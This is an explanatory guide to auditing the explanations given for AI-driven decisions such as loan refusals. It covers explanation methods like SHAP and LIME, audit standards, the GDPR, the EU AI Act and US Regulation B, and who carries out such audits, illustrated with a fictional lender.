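# Auditing the Explanations Given for AI Decisions

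## What is an explanation process, and what does it mean to audit one?

Banks, employers, public agencies and online platforms use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit, and which posts stay online. Laws in several jurisdictions entitle the person subject to such a decision, the *affected person*, to some account of how it was made. In US lending, this duty dates back to 1976, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). A lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms must send an *adverse action notice* stating its principal reasons. An audit of explanations checks whether organisations send them, whether they are accurate, whether people can understand them, and whether anyone acts when one turns out to be wrong.

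An *explanation process* is everything that turns a model's output into the explanation a person receives: the method that picks the reasons, the wording, the delivery, the answers to follow-up requests and the human review. An audit of this process covers more than software, because a lender can compute the right reasons and still send the wrong letter.

### One refusal, from score to review

Larkfield is a fictional US lender. It refuses 40,000 applications a year and sends each refused applicant a letter with up to four reasons, for a total of up to 160,000 reasons a year. The figure of four follows the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the notice rule, which sets no fixed number but treats more than four reasons as unlikely to help the applicant. The outside firm that built Larkfield's scoring model is the *provider*, and Larkfield,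 which uses the model, is the *deployer*.

Ruth Hale, also fictional, applies for a $12,000 loan. The model uses her application and credit file to estimate a 31% chance that she will default. Larkfield refuses anyone above 20%. If her file contains a missed payment that belongs to somebody else, the letter will give a reason that is untrue of her even if every later step works perfectly. Some lenders combine a score with human judgement, and under the CFPB commentary their reasons must come from the part that the applicant failed. If Ruth had passed the score and a loan officer had refused her, reasons computed from the score would be wrong.

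Next, a method picks the reasons. Larkfield's model is too complex to read, so separate software works out how much each piece of information moved her score from the average applicant's 12%. Card balances close to their limits added 9 percentage points, a missed payment 6, a short time in her job 4 and several recent credit applications 3. Her income subtracted 3. Together these make up the 19-point difference between the average and her score of 31%.

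The comparison with the average applicant is a choice, and a different baseline can change the order of the reasons in the letter. The CFPB commentary accepts at least two baselines for a points-based score: the average for applicants who only just passed, or the average for all applicants. Suppose someone earns 20 points for card use and 30 for time in the job. If those who only just passed average 35 and 40, the shortfalls are 15 and 10, so the letter lists card use first. If all applicants average 38 and 52, the shortfalls are 18 and 22, so it lists time in the job first. Grouping the inputs also makes it harder to choose a specific reason. As *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out, a large contribution from a group of card-related fields does not show whether the notice should name high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

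The next step is to put the reasons into words. Larkfield keeps a table that pairs each model input with a phrase, and one bad pairing will misinform everyone who receives that phrase. Even a correct phrase can leave out useful information. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Some developers would instead have a language model write the text. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), the language model receives the three most influential inputs and a profile of the person, including protected attributes that played no part in the prediction. Two people with the same score and the same reasons could then get differently worded explanations because their profiles differ.

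The letter can also fail in more mundane ways. It may go to an old address, the template may cut off the last two reasons, or a batch job may stall so that the letters go out after the deadline.

Ruth rings up to ask which card the letter means. To answer, the staff need the *decision log*, which is the stored record of her inputs, the model version, the output, the explanation sent and any human action. If Larkfield has since replaced the model and recomputes her reasons with the new one, she gets an explanation of the new model's output instead of the original decision.

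Finally, Ruth asks for a human review. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, advises organisations in *What goes into an explanation?* to tell people whom to contact, how long the review will take and what the reviewer will consider. This helps little if the reviewer just looks at the score and agrees with it. Damen, Wiersma and colleagues warn in *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits* that explanations can encourage this habit, known as automation bias, by making a system look more reliable than it is. The review can also fail less visibly if the reviewer accepts that the missed payment was not Ruth's but upholds the refusal on other grounds, and nobody tells her what they are.

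A fault in 1% of Larkfield's refusals affects 400 people a year. Ruth sees only one letter, and a wrong letter looks much like a right one. To find the fault, somebody has to compare many letters with the records behind them.

### Ways of explaining a model

Ruth's letter is a *local* explanation, an account of one decision. A web page listing the inputs that matter most across all of Larkfield's decisions would be a *global* explanation. The web page cannot replace the letter because, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin noted in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), inputs that matter globally may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa. For the ICO, an explanation can also be an account of how an organisation governed the design and use of its system. That account may reassure Ruth, but it does not tell her why she was refused.

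Some models, such as a scorecard that adds up points or a short decision tree, need no extra explanation method because people can read them directly. Lundberg and Lee write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. This no longer works when the model is large, because nobody can take in a formula with hundreds of weights. A lender using a readable scorecard must still choose a baseline before it can say which factors hurt an applicant most.

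For other models, organisations use *post-hoc* explanations, which a separate method computes after the fact. Three methods are common, and each produces a different kind of claim about the model.

**SHAP**, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, divides the difference between the average prediction and the prediction for one case among the inputs. An input's apparent contribution can depend on the order in which the inputs are added, so SHAP averages over all orders. The result is a sum, f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₘ, where f(x) is the score, φ₀ is the average prediction and each remaining φ is one input's share. Ruth's figures have this form: 31 = 12 + 9 + 6 + 4 + 3 − 3. The inputs' shares are meant to account for the difference between her score and the average. Fixing the top factor would not necessarily reverse the decision, since she missed the cut-off by 11 points and card balances account for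 only 9. Exact SHAP values take a lot of computing when there are many inputs. Some of the shortcuts that Lundberg and Lee describe treat the inputs as independent, but a person's income and card limit rarely are.

**LIME**, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula is meant to describe roughly how the model behaves near that case. If the model's output curves sharply even in that small region, there may be no simple formula that describes it faithfully, though Ribeiro and colleagues note that the quality of the fit can be measured and reported. LIME also draws its copies at random, so two runs on Ruth's file can produce different lists of reasons. That is awkward for a lender because, as *SHAP Stability in Credit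 Risk Management* (2025) stresses, notices and audits both depend on consistent reasons.

**Counterfactual explanations** claim that the model would have returned a different result if certain inputs had changed and all others had stayed the same. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), give the example of a lender that refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant with £45,000. Anyone who can run the model can check such a claim. But many of these claims can be true of one refusal, so somebody has to choose among them, and the smallest change is not always one the person can make. The claim also doesn't extend to life outside the model, where changing one input can change another, as when Ruth changes jobs to earn more and her time in the job drops to zero.

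Whichever method a lender uses, the property that matters most to an auditor is *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation accurately describes what drove the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where legal consequences follow. Faithfulness is also separate from whether the decision was right. Damen and colleagues built a small credit model and tested it on 200 loans. It marked 59 as bad risks, but 38 of those were good. A faithful explanation of any of those 38 decisions would accurately describe how the model went wrong. Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so tests of it rely on proxies. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied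 Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different things.

### What makes a check an audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and comparing it with set criteria. A data scientist at Larkfield who reads fifty letters to see whether the reasons look sensible is doing something useful, but it is not an audit under this definition.

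The *audit criterion* is the stated requirement, which can come from a statute or from the organisation's own policy. Without one, a process cannot fail an audit. For Larkfield, the criterion might require every refusal letter to name the factors that counted most against the applicant, as computed with the model version that scored the application. Evidence means records and other information that someone else could verify, such as the decision log and copies of the letters. The judgement has to be independent of the people who run the process. A separate unit of Larkfield makes it in an *internal audit*, and an outside body makes it in an *external audit*. The auditor then reports the conclusion and its basis, so that others can rely on it or dispute it.

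Auditors can evaluate an explanation process even if people can't interpret the model. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines auditability as the capacity for systematic, independent evaluation against set standards, whether or not the system is explainable. Documentation, traceable data and access to logs matter more for an audit than explainability.

Auditors test any safeguard in two ways. A *design test* checks whether the safeguard would work if people followed it, and an *operating test* checks whether it did work over a period. Suppose the provider adds a new input to the model, Larkfield's table of phrases has no phrase for it, and the software skips to the next reason on the list. If no procedure calls for updating the table, the design is at fault, and staff who follow every procedure will still send wrong letters. If a procedure does call for it but somebody forgets for three weeks,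 the design was sound but staff didn't carry it out. Larkfield sends about 2,300 letters in that time.

Some of these tests give stronger evidence than others. *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for audits of financial controls, ranks them by the evidence they produce. Asking staff produces the least and is never enough alone. Watching them work produces more, inspecting documents produces more still, and *reperformance*, in which the auditor repeats the step and compares results, ordinarily produces the most. The ranking also applies to explanations, but even reperformance has a limit. If an auditor recomputes Ruth's reasons with Larkfield's own software and gets the same four, this shows that the letter matches the method. The auditor still needs separate tests to check whether the method matches the model.

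How firmly an auditor can conclude depends on the work done. The main international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), sets out two levels. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, for example that Larkfield's letters met the criterion in all material respects. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the letters did not meet the criterion. The two conclusions can sound alike, but one giving limited assurance may rest on far fewer letters. Even reasonable assurance does not guarantee that every letter was right.

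### Auditing explanations and auditing with them

An audit of an explanation process tests the explanations themselves. Much writing on explainable AI and audit instead concerns auditors who use explanations to examine a model for bias. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), for example, describes a tool that queries a hiring model twice per decision, flags rejections that would have been acceptances if stand-ins for protected traits had not lowered the score, and gives the auditor a ranked list. The auditor relies on the explanation to judge whether the model treats people fairly.

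An organisation can pass either audit and fail the other. When Damen and colleagues ran LIME on one loan application, it gave a low checking account and the applicant's young age as the main drivers of a bad rating. Suppose a lender's model really works that way. A letter that names age is faithful, but the lender may still have a discrimination problem. A letter that leaves age out and lists three harmless factors fails the audit of explanations and hides the problem from the applicant, who has the most reason to complain. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* notes that the US notices are meant to discourage discrimination, which they can do only if a lender cannot replace the real reason with an innocuous one.

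Whether an output is part of an explanation process can also depend on how it is used. The hiring tool's output includes a statement that a candidate could use to contest a rejection. Once an employer sends that statement to the candidate, it becomes part of the employer's explanation process, and an auditor of explanations would have to test it like any other explanation.

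## What does the law require an explanation to contain?

Auditors take most of their criteria for explanations from statutes, but legislators rarely write statutes with auditors in mind. An auditor has to turn a duty to give "meaningful information" into a list of things that a letter either contains or lacks. The laws also differ on who must give the explanation and whether the affected person has to ask for it. The main laws for credit, hiring and public services are EU data protection and AI law, US lending rules and the UK's rules on automated decisions. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires online platforms that remove a post to give its author reasons.

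### The GDPR and its right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places its duties on the *controller*, the organisation that determines why and how to process personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A controller may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

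Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require controllers to give people information they can use to contest a decision. Article 13 applies when a controller collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks. All three require "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Controllers usually send the notices under Articles 13 and 14 before making any decision, so those notices can give only a global explanation. A person can make a request under Article 15 after a refusal, and the controller normally has one month to answer.

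A dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month led to a ruling on what the phrase means. An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, identified as CK in the court papers, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The agency had not refused her itself. But the EU's top court had already held, in a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, that a score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* recounts.

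The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic to CK. The agency had provided only a score and a statement that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It lost in 2019 but still told her nothing more. The City of Vienna then declined to enforce the judgment because it considered that the agency had said enough. CK challenged that decision, and the Vienna court hearing her case sent questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered them in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

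The Court held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The word "actually" makes faithfulness part of the legal standard, so an account of how the agency's scoring generally works, or was supposed to work, would not be enough if the agency scored CK in some other way.

The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so a bare formula is not enough. If the agency had sent CK an equation with forty weights, a statistician might have been able to recompute her score, but CK would have been no better able to argue that the refusal was wrong. The Court ruled out a detailed description of every step for the same reason. It also held that the controller must provide an explanation even if the system is complicated. At a minimum, the person must be able to understand which of their personal data were used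 in the decision.

For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This amounts to a counterfactual explanation, so an auditor can check it by rerunning the model with the changed data. The Court left it to the Vienna court to decide whether such a statement would be enough, so an auditor shouldn't fail an explanation just because it takes another form.

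A more basic fault in CK's file was that, according to the Vienna court, the information she received showed very good credit standing, while the profile used to refuse her showed her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she could obtain the actual profile through her right of access, and that an explanation of any difference between the two results was part of the logic she was entitled to know. An auditor of a credit agency should therefore compare each explanation with the score the agency sent to its business customer. If the agency calculates a second score to answer access requests, the explanation may accurately describe that score instead of the one the customer received.

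### Checking the explanation, and the trade-secret problem

The Vienna court had wanted CK to be able to check the explanation herself. Its expert listed the minimum she should be given: the data the agency used, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With this information, CK or somebody helping her could have seen whether the agency treated her like everyone else.

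The Court of Justice requires an explanation that lets the person understand the decision and contest it, and it did not adopt the list as a minimum. Much of the detail an expert needs to verify an explanation would make it unreadable. CK can separately demand her personal data and have any errors corrected, but only someone with access to the system can check whether the agency applied the rule it described.

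Trade secrets can further limit what a person is told. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a business secret, but the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A controller that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

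This gives the auditor a fairly clear test. Whenever an answer withholds something as secret, there should be a record that the controller submitted the material to an authority or court. If the file contains only a letter citing trade secrecy, the controller has failed the test. The authority or court decides whether the full answer would have revealed a secret, so the auditor need not form a view.

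The judgment sets no deadline for submitting the material. Many controllers will never have to submit it, because they can write an intelligible explanation without revealing a formula. The legislation may also change. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* described as still under negotiation in the summer of 2026.

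### The EU AI Act and the dates that moved

The EU AI Act adds duties for *high-risk* systems. Those listed in Annex III include systems for credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. Three of the Act's articles deal with explanation, each with a different recipient or purpose.

Article 13 concerns what the provider tells the deployer. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires a design transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output, and instructions that are complete, correct and clear. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining its output. Because of this qualifier, the provider of an opaque model might argue that the model has no such capabilities and leave the item blank. The lender that bought the model would then have to produce an explanation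 without that information.

Another weakness in the drafting is that Article 13 ties the required degree of transparency to duties in the same chapter of the Act, while the affected person's right to an explanation is in a later chapter. A provider could argue that it met Article 13 even though its customers cannot explain their decisions to the people they refuse. An auditor of a deployer should check early on whether the provider's instructions support the explanations the deployer sends.

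Article 26(11), which activeMind.legal reproduces, requires deployers of high-risk systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system's use. It does not require deployers to give reasons, and it does not set a time for the notice. A recital of the Act, which guides interpretation but is not binding, adds that the notice should cover the system's purpose and the right to an explanation. Under Article 26(7), employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

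Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of an Annex III system, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Because the harm test depends on the person's own view, a deployer has little basis for refusing a request simply because it sees no harm.

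The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 26, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The final text neither amends Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, nor gives it a new date. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general date in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision.

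Article 86 probably has no practical effect yet. It covers only decisions involving high-risk systems, and systems become high-risk under Article 6, which is in Section 1 and was postponed. The Commission took this view in December 2025, in slides that the Council of the EU circulated as *Omnibus VII* (2025). The slides do not bind a court and concerned the proposal, but the final regulation postponed the same three sections, so the reasoning still applies. Annex III lists systems for the purposes of Article 6, which weakens the argument that Article 86 already applies because it needs only a system "listed in Annex III". An auditor working before December 2027 can test whether a deployer is ready for Article 86, but should be cautious about reporting a breach.

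Older systems may stay outside the Act for much longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital of the European Parliament and Council's amendment, what counts is the date the first unit of that type and model reached the market, and later units of the same design share the exemption. A bank could start using a credit model in 2029 and not have to give an Article 86 explanation because the provider first sold that model in 2026. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. The auditor therefore needs the date of first sale and a history of design changes before testing any explanations. The GDPR applies to these systems throughout.

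### Specific reasons in US lending

The US duty is older and narrower. It comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and applies to lenders whether or not they use AI. Under section 1002.9, a lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The notice must either give the reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them within 60 days. If the applicant asks, the lender has 30 days to reply.

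The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The regulation explicitly rules out saying only that the refusal was based on the lender's internal standards or policies, or that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score. Although the software refused Ruth Hale because her default risk exceeded 20%, Larkfield cannot simply tell her that and has to name what raised the risk.

The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that the lender may not omit a principal reason, even if the applicant would find it baffling. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for a model's low score, the notice has to mention it. A lender also may not pick the nearest phrase on the regulation's sample form if the real reason isn't there.

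Two CFPB circulars apply these rules to complex models. In Circular 2022-03, the agency takes the position that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. It adds in Circular 2023-03 that ticking an item on the sample form is no defence if the item is inaccurate or too vague. Both circulars interpret existing duties, and the agency can withdraw them without changing the regulation. An auditor should therefore take the criterion from section 1002.9 and its commentary, and cite a circular only after confirming that it was in effect on the date of the decision.

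The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a final rule amending Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. The rule's summary covers disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, but not the duty to give reasons. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists the same three changes. The most far-reaching removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could breach the regulation because of its effects on a protected group. An input that disadvantages one group may now be harder to challenge under Regulation B, but the lender must still name it if it was a principal reason for a refusal. The notice may now be one of the few places where such an input is disclosed.

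### The UK and Colorado

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten the part on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. They allow solely automated decisions more widely than EU law does, with tighter limits on decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health data. Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated. The controller must give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

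Article 22C does not specify what the information must include. The UK's right of access still covers the logic involved. UK courts may consider the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling but are not bound by it. An auditor who fails a UK lender for sending only a formula is therefore relying on the general duty to be intelligible, and the audit report should state that basis.

The UK rules are clearer about which decisions they cover. A decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it, so the safeguards still apply if a lender's employee merely clicks "confirm". The extent of profiling is relevant to whether human involvement was meaningful.

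As enacted in 2024, Colorado's broad AI law required a deployer to tell people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, how much and in what way AI contributed, and what types of data the AI used and where the data came from. It also required deployers to let people correct wrong data and appeal. This goes further than Regulation B, which does not require a lender to mention AI. However, the law is an awkward source of audit criteria because legislators voted in 2025 to postpone its start from February to June 2026. An auditor must establish which version, if any, was in force when the deployer made the decision.

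### Where the duties conflict or stay vague

Suppose Larkfield refused Ruth in the EU by purely automated means and sent her the same letter, which gives four reasons: her card balances, a missed payment, her short time in the job and her recent credit applications. In the US, the letter meets the criterion if those were the principal reasons. It would probably fail as an answer to an access request under Article 15, because Ruth can't tell from the four reasons which of her data the model used. Her income also went into the score, but the letter leaves it out because it helped her.

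Conversely, a page describing all the data and how various changes would have affected the result might satisfy EU law but leave a US applicant unsure which factors counted most. Larkfield cannot solve this by listing everything in the US notice, because according to the CFPB commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A lender that operates in both places is better off with two documents, which the auditor tests against separate criteria.

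The role of human staff causes more trouble, because it determines which duty applies. Suppose a loan officer opens 1,000 files that the model has marked for refusal, spends ten seconds on each and overrules the model twice. Formally, a human made every decision, so the lender may treat Article 22 of the GDPR as irrelevant. In the UK, such a brief review would be unlikely to count as meaningful human involvement. Article 86 of the AI Act would apply either way once there are high-risk systems, since it covers any decision based on the system's output. Regulation B also applies either way. An auditor who accepts the lender's description of the decisions as human may leave out the strictest criterion, so the audit has to start by checking how long reviewers spent and how often they changed the result.

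Article 86 also does not apply if other EU law already provides the same right. For a solely automated refusal, that law would ordinarily be Article 15 of the GDPR. But Article 15 concerns the logic of the processing, while Article 86 concerns the main elements of the decision, and it is unclear whether a person can use Article 86 to claim what Article 15 leaves out. Until a court settles this, the cautious criterion is that an explanation should satisfy both articles.

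The auditor's sample also depends on the law. In the US, Larkfield should send a notice for each of its 40,000 refusals, so the auditor can sample from all of them. In the EU, people have a right to an explanation only if they request one. If 300 people asked, the auditor could find that all 300 got good answers and still learn nothing about the other 39,700, some of whom may not have known that software was involved. The auditor therefore also needs to test the earlier notices on people who never asked.

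Finally, none of these laws defines its main terms numerically. If Ruth's fourth reason had added 3 percentage points to her score and a fifth had added 2.9, an auditor could not tell from Regulation B whether the fifth was "principal". "Meaningful" and "main elements" are no more exact. Two competent auditors could therefore set different thresholds and reach opposite conclusions about the same letters. The remedy is to write down the threshold before looking at any results and print it in the report, so that readers can see how much of the finding comes from the law and how much from the auditor's interpretation.

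### The duties as audit criteria

The table gives examples of failures an auditor can test for, based on the readings of the law above. Testing for any of them requires records of what the organisation decided and what it sent.

| Duty | Who owes it | What the person or deployer must learn | When | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) | Controller | That it makes solely automated decisions, the logic involved, and their significance and likely consequences | On collecting data from the person; within a month at the latest if the data come from elsewhere | The notice omits automated decisions that the decision log shows, or describes a model the controller no longer uses |
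| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller, including a credit agency if a lender draws strongly on its score | The procedure and principles actually applied, including which of the person's data went into the decision | Within one month of a request, with up to two more if requests are complex or numerous | The answer is only a formula, omits data the model used, explains a different score, or withholds a trade secret that the controller never submitted to an authority or court |
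| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Controller relying on a contract or consent | How to obtain human intervention, give a view and contest the decision | The controller must report what it did within one month of a request, with the same extension | No route exists, or the reviewer has no power to change the result |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Provider, to the deployer | How to interpret the output and, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain it | With the system, from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems | The instructions describe reasons that the software does not produce, or staff cannot interpret the output by following them |
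| EU AI Act, Article 26(11) | Deployer | That a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about the person | From 2 December 2027; the paragraph fixes no moment | People whose cases went through the system received no notice |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | On request, with no stated deadline; formally since 2 August 2026, probably without effect until 2 December 2027 | The answer describes the system in general but not this decision, or hides how staff used the output |
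| US Regulation B, section 1002.9 | Lender | The specific principal reasons for the refusal | Within 30 days of a completed application, or of a request if the notice offered reasons on request | A stated reason played no part, a principal reason is missing, or the notice cites only a low score or internal policy |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Controller | Information about the decision, and how to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it | The article sets no deadline | The person hears nothing about the decision, or the reviewer merely confirms the score |

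## Who carries out these audits, and how independent are they?

The laws that require explanations mostly do not specify who should check them. At Larkfield, the people who could test the refusal letters range from the team that runs the scoring software to a campaign group that has never seen it. The team can read every decision log, but it would be testing its own work. Although the campaign group is independent of Larkfield, it may have only the letters that applicants choose to share.

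A reader cannot tell from the word "audit" which of these people did the work. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey that catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations in or close to the field, warns that without widely used standards it is hard to verify claims that an AI system has been audited. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 papers on AI audits that look beyond the model to the system around it. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and most of those did not state the auditor's position or qualifications. About two-thirds described several parties sharing the work, and it was often unclear who led the audit or was accountable for the result.

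The table shows the usual arrangements, starting with the auditors closest to the system.

| Auditor | Mandate | Access | Who pays | Who reads the report | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team that runs the system | Internal policy | Everything except what the provider withholds | The organisation | Its own managers | The team corrects the fault |
| Compliance or model validation | Internal policy, sometimes backed by a supervisor's rules | Much the same, on request | The organisation | Senior management | Refusal to approve a model, if policy allows it |
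| Internal audit | A charter from the board | The organisation's records and staff | The organisation | The board and management | A finding that management must answer |
| Paid outside firm | A contract | Whatever the contract grants | The client | The client and anyone it chooses to show | An unfavourable conclusion |
| Certification body | A contract, under international standards | Records of the management system, less what the client withholds | The client | The client; outsiders learn only the certificate's status and scope | Suspension or loss of the certificate |
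| Regulator | Statute | Legal power to demand documents and inspect | Taxpayers or the industry | The regulator, and sometimes the public | Orders and fines |
| National audit office | Statute, mainly for public bodies | Government records and systems | Taxpayers | Parliament and the public | Publicity and questions in parliament |
| Researchers and campaign groups | None | Public material, people's own letters, documents from court cases | Grants and donations | The public | Publicity, a complaint or a lawsuit |

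### Three lines inside the organisation

Many banks and other large organisations divide responsibility for risk into three lines. The *first line* runs the product and manages its risks from day to day. The *second line*, which includes compliance and model validation, helps with that work and challenges it. The *third line*, internal audit, tests the work of the other two and reports to the board.

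Larkfield's first line is its credit operations team. By reading a batch of letters every week, the team may notice that a common reason has suddenly stopped appearing. But it is badly placed to question its own choices, since the analyst who chose the average applicant as the baseline for the reasons is unlikely to report that choice as a fault.

In the second line, the validation team can recompute the reasons before a new model version goes live, while compliance staff compare the letters with Regulation B. Both groups are further from the daily work, but if compliance staff wrote the table of phrases, they have a stake in it too.

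Internal auditors don't run the model, write the letters, or report to the head of lending, so they are independent of the process, but Larkfield still pays their salaries. If they find 400 wrong letters, the board will hear about it, but people outside the company may not.

Internal auditors also have limited access if another firm built the model. They can open Larkfield's decision log, but they cannot inspect the provider's code unless the contract allows it. Davis and colleagues cite an ethics audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, which relied on outside partners for models and training data. This reliance limited what the company and its auditors could examine. A deployer that wants its explanations audited should therefore negotiate audit rights before it buys the model.

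### When internal audit builds the explanation layer

The EU AI Act does not require internal audit, but Damen and colleagues, who work for the consultancy Protiviti, argue that internal auditors should advise management on governing AI and give assurance that the controls work. The auditors would begin with the organisation's policies, then assess whether the system's explanations are accurate and understandable, and whether human reviewers have the tools, authority and expertise to overrule the system. They would use logs of decisions, interventions and model updates to check whether the controls worked over time.

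Some systems have no means of explaining their outputs. Damen and colleagues treat this as a design deficiency, which may be so serious that there is no point in testing how the system operates. If the system is already in use, however, they think auditors may have to do more than report the deficiency. They may have to add an *explanation layer* (post-hoc software such as SHAP or LIME) and use it for their own tests.

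Where a second line exists, Damen and colleagues expect internal audit to return the problem to the first and second lines. Outside finance, there is often no second line to challenge the model, so internal audit takes on both the second- and third-line roles. Damen and colleagues add that the auditors would probably need outside expertise. Consultancies sell that expertise and so have a commercial interest in this advice, but many audit departments would struggle to do the work alone.

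Auditors who also help produce the explanations can lose their independence. Suppose Larkfield's internal auditors run SHAP on 200 refused applications to see what drives the scores. At this stage they have only gathered evidence, and no applicant depends on their software. If Larkfield then uses the same software to write its letters, the auditors have built part of the explanation process, and somebody else should audit it the following year.

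### The provider's own check under the AI Act

The Act requires a *conformity assessment*, a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's technical requirements before it goes on the market. In most cases the provider carries it out. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III follow a procedure called internal control, which involves no outside body. Those points cover most decisions that people are likely to want explained, including credit and hiring.

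Under internal control, the provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its technical documentation against the requirements. It also checks that its development process and plans for monitoring the system match that documentation. Finally, in the wording of INNOQ's *Annex VI*, it "declares on its sole responsibility" that the system complies.

An outside check by a *notified body*, an organisation designated by a member state, is compulsory only in narrow cases. Among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, may require this check. Even for these, a provider that has fully applied the official European standards can usually choose internal control instead. AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure in the law for that product, which may involve an outside body. The 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex clarifies that manufacturers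 need not use an outside body merely because a product contains high-risk AI.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to the rest of Annex III. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the work.

A conformity assessment provides little information about the letters that explain decisions, no matter who performs it. It covers Article 13, so it should address whether a deployer can interpret the system's output, but it does not cover the deployer's duty under Article 86 to explain a decision to the affected person. A provider could correctly declare that its credit model conforms while a bank using the model sends thousands of wrong explanations. The provider must repeat the assessment if the system is substantially modified, but a bank's changes to its table of phrases would not normally trigger a new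 assessment.

### Paid firms and the reports they write

An organisation can hire an accounting firm or a specialist in AI testing for an outside opinion. Either may report under ISAE 3000, which requires the report to identify the criteria and the level of assurance, summarise the work done, and state the conclusion. Damen and colleagues suggest that internal auditors could follow the same standard, which would make it easier for an outside firm to check or supplement their findings.

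However, ISAE 3000 contains no criteria for explanations. Larkfield could commission a report on whether every refused applicant received a letter with at least one reason within 30 days. The audit firm might give reasonable assurance, the higher level, even if every reason was false. Readers therefore need to know the criterion to interpret the conclusion.

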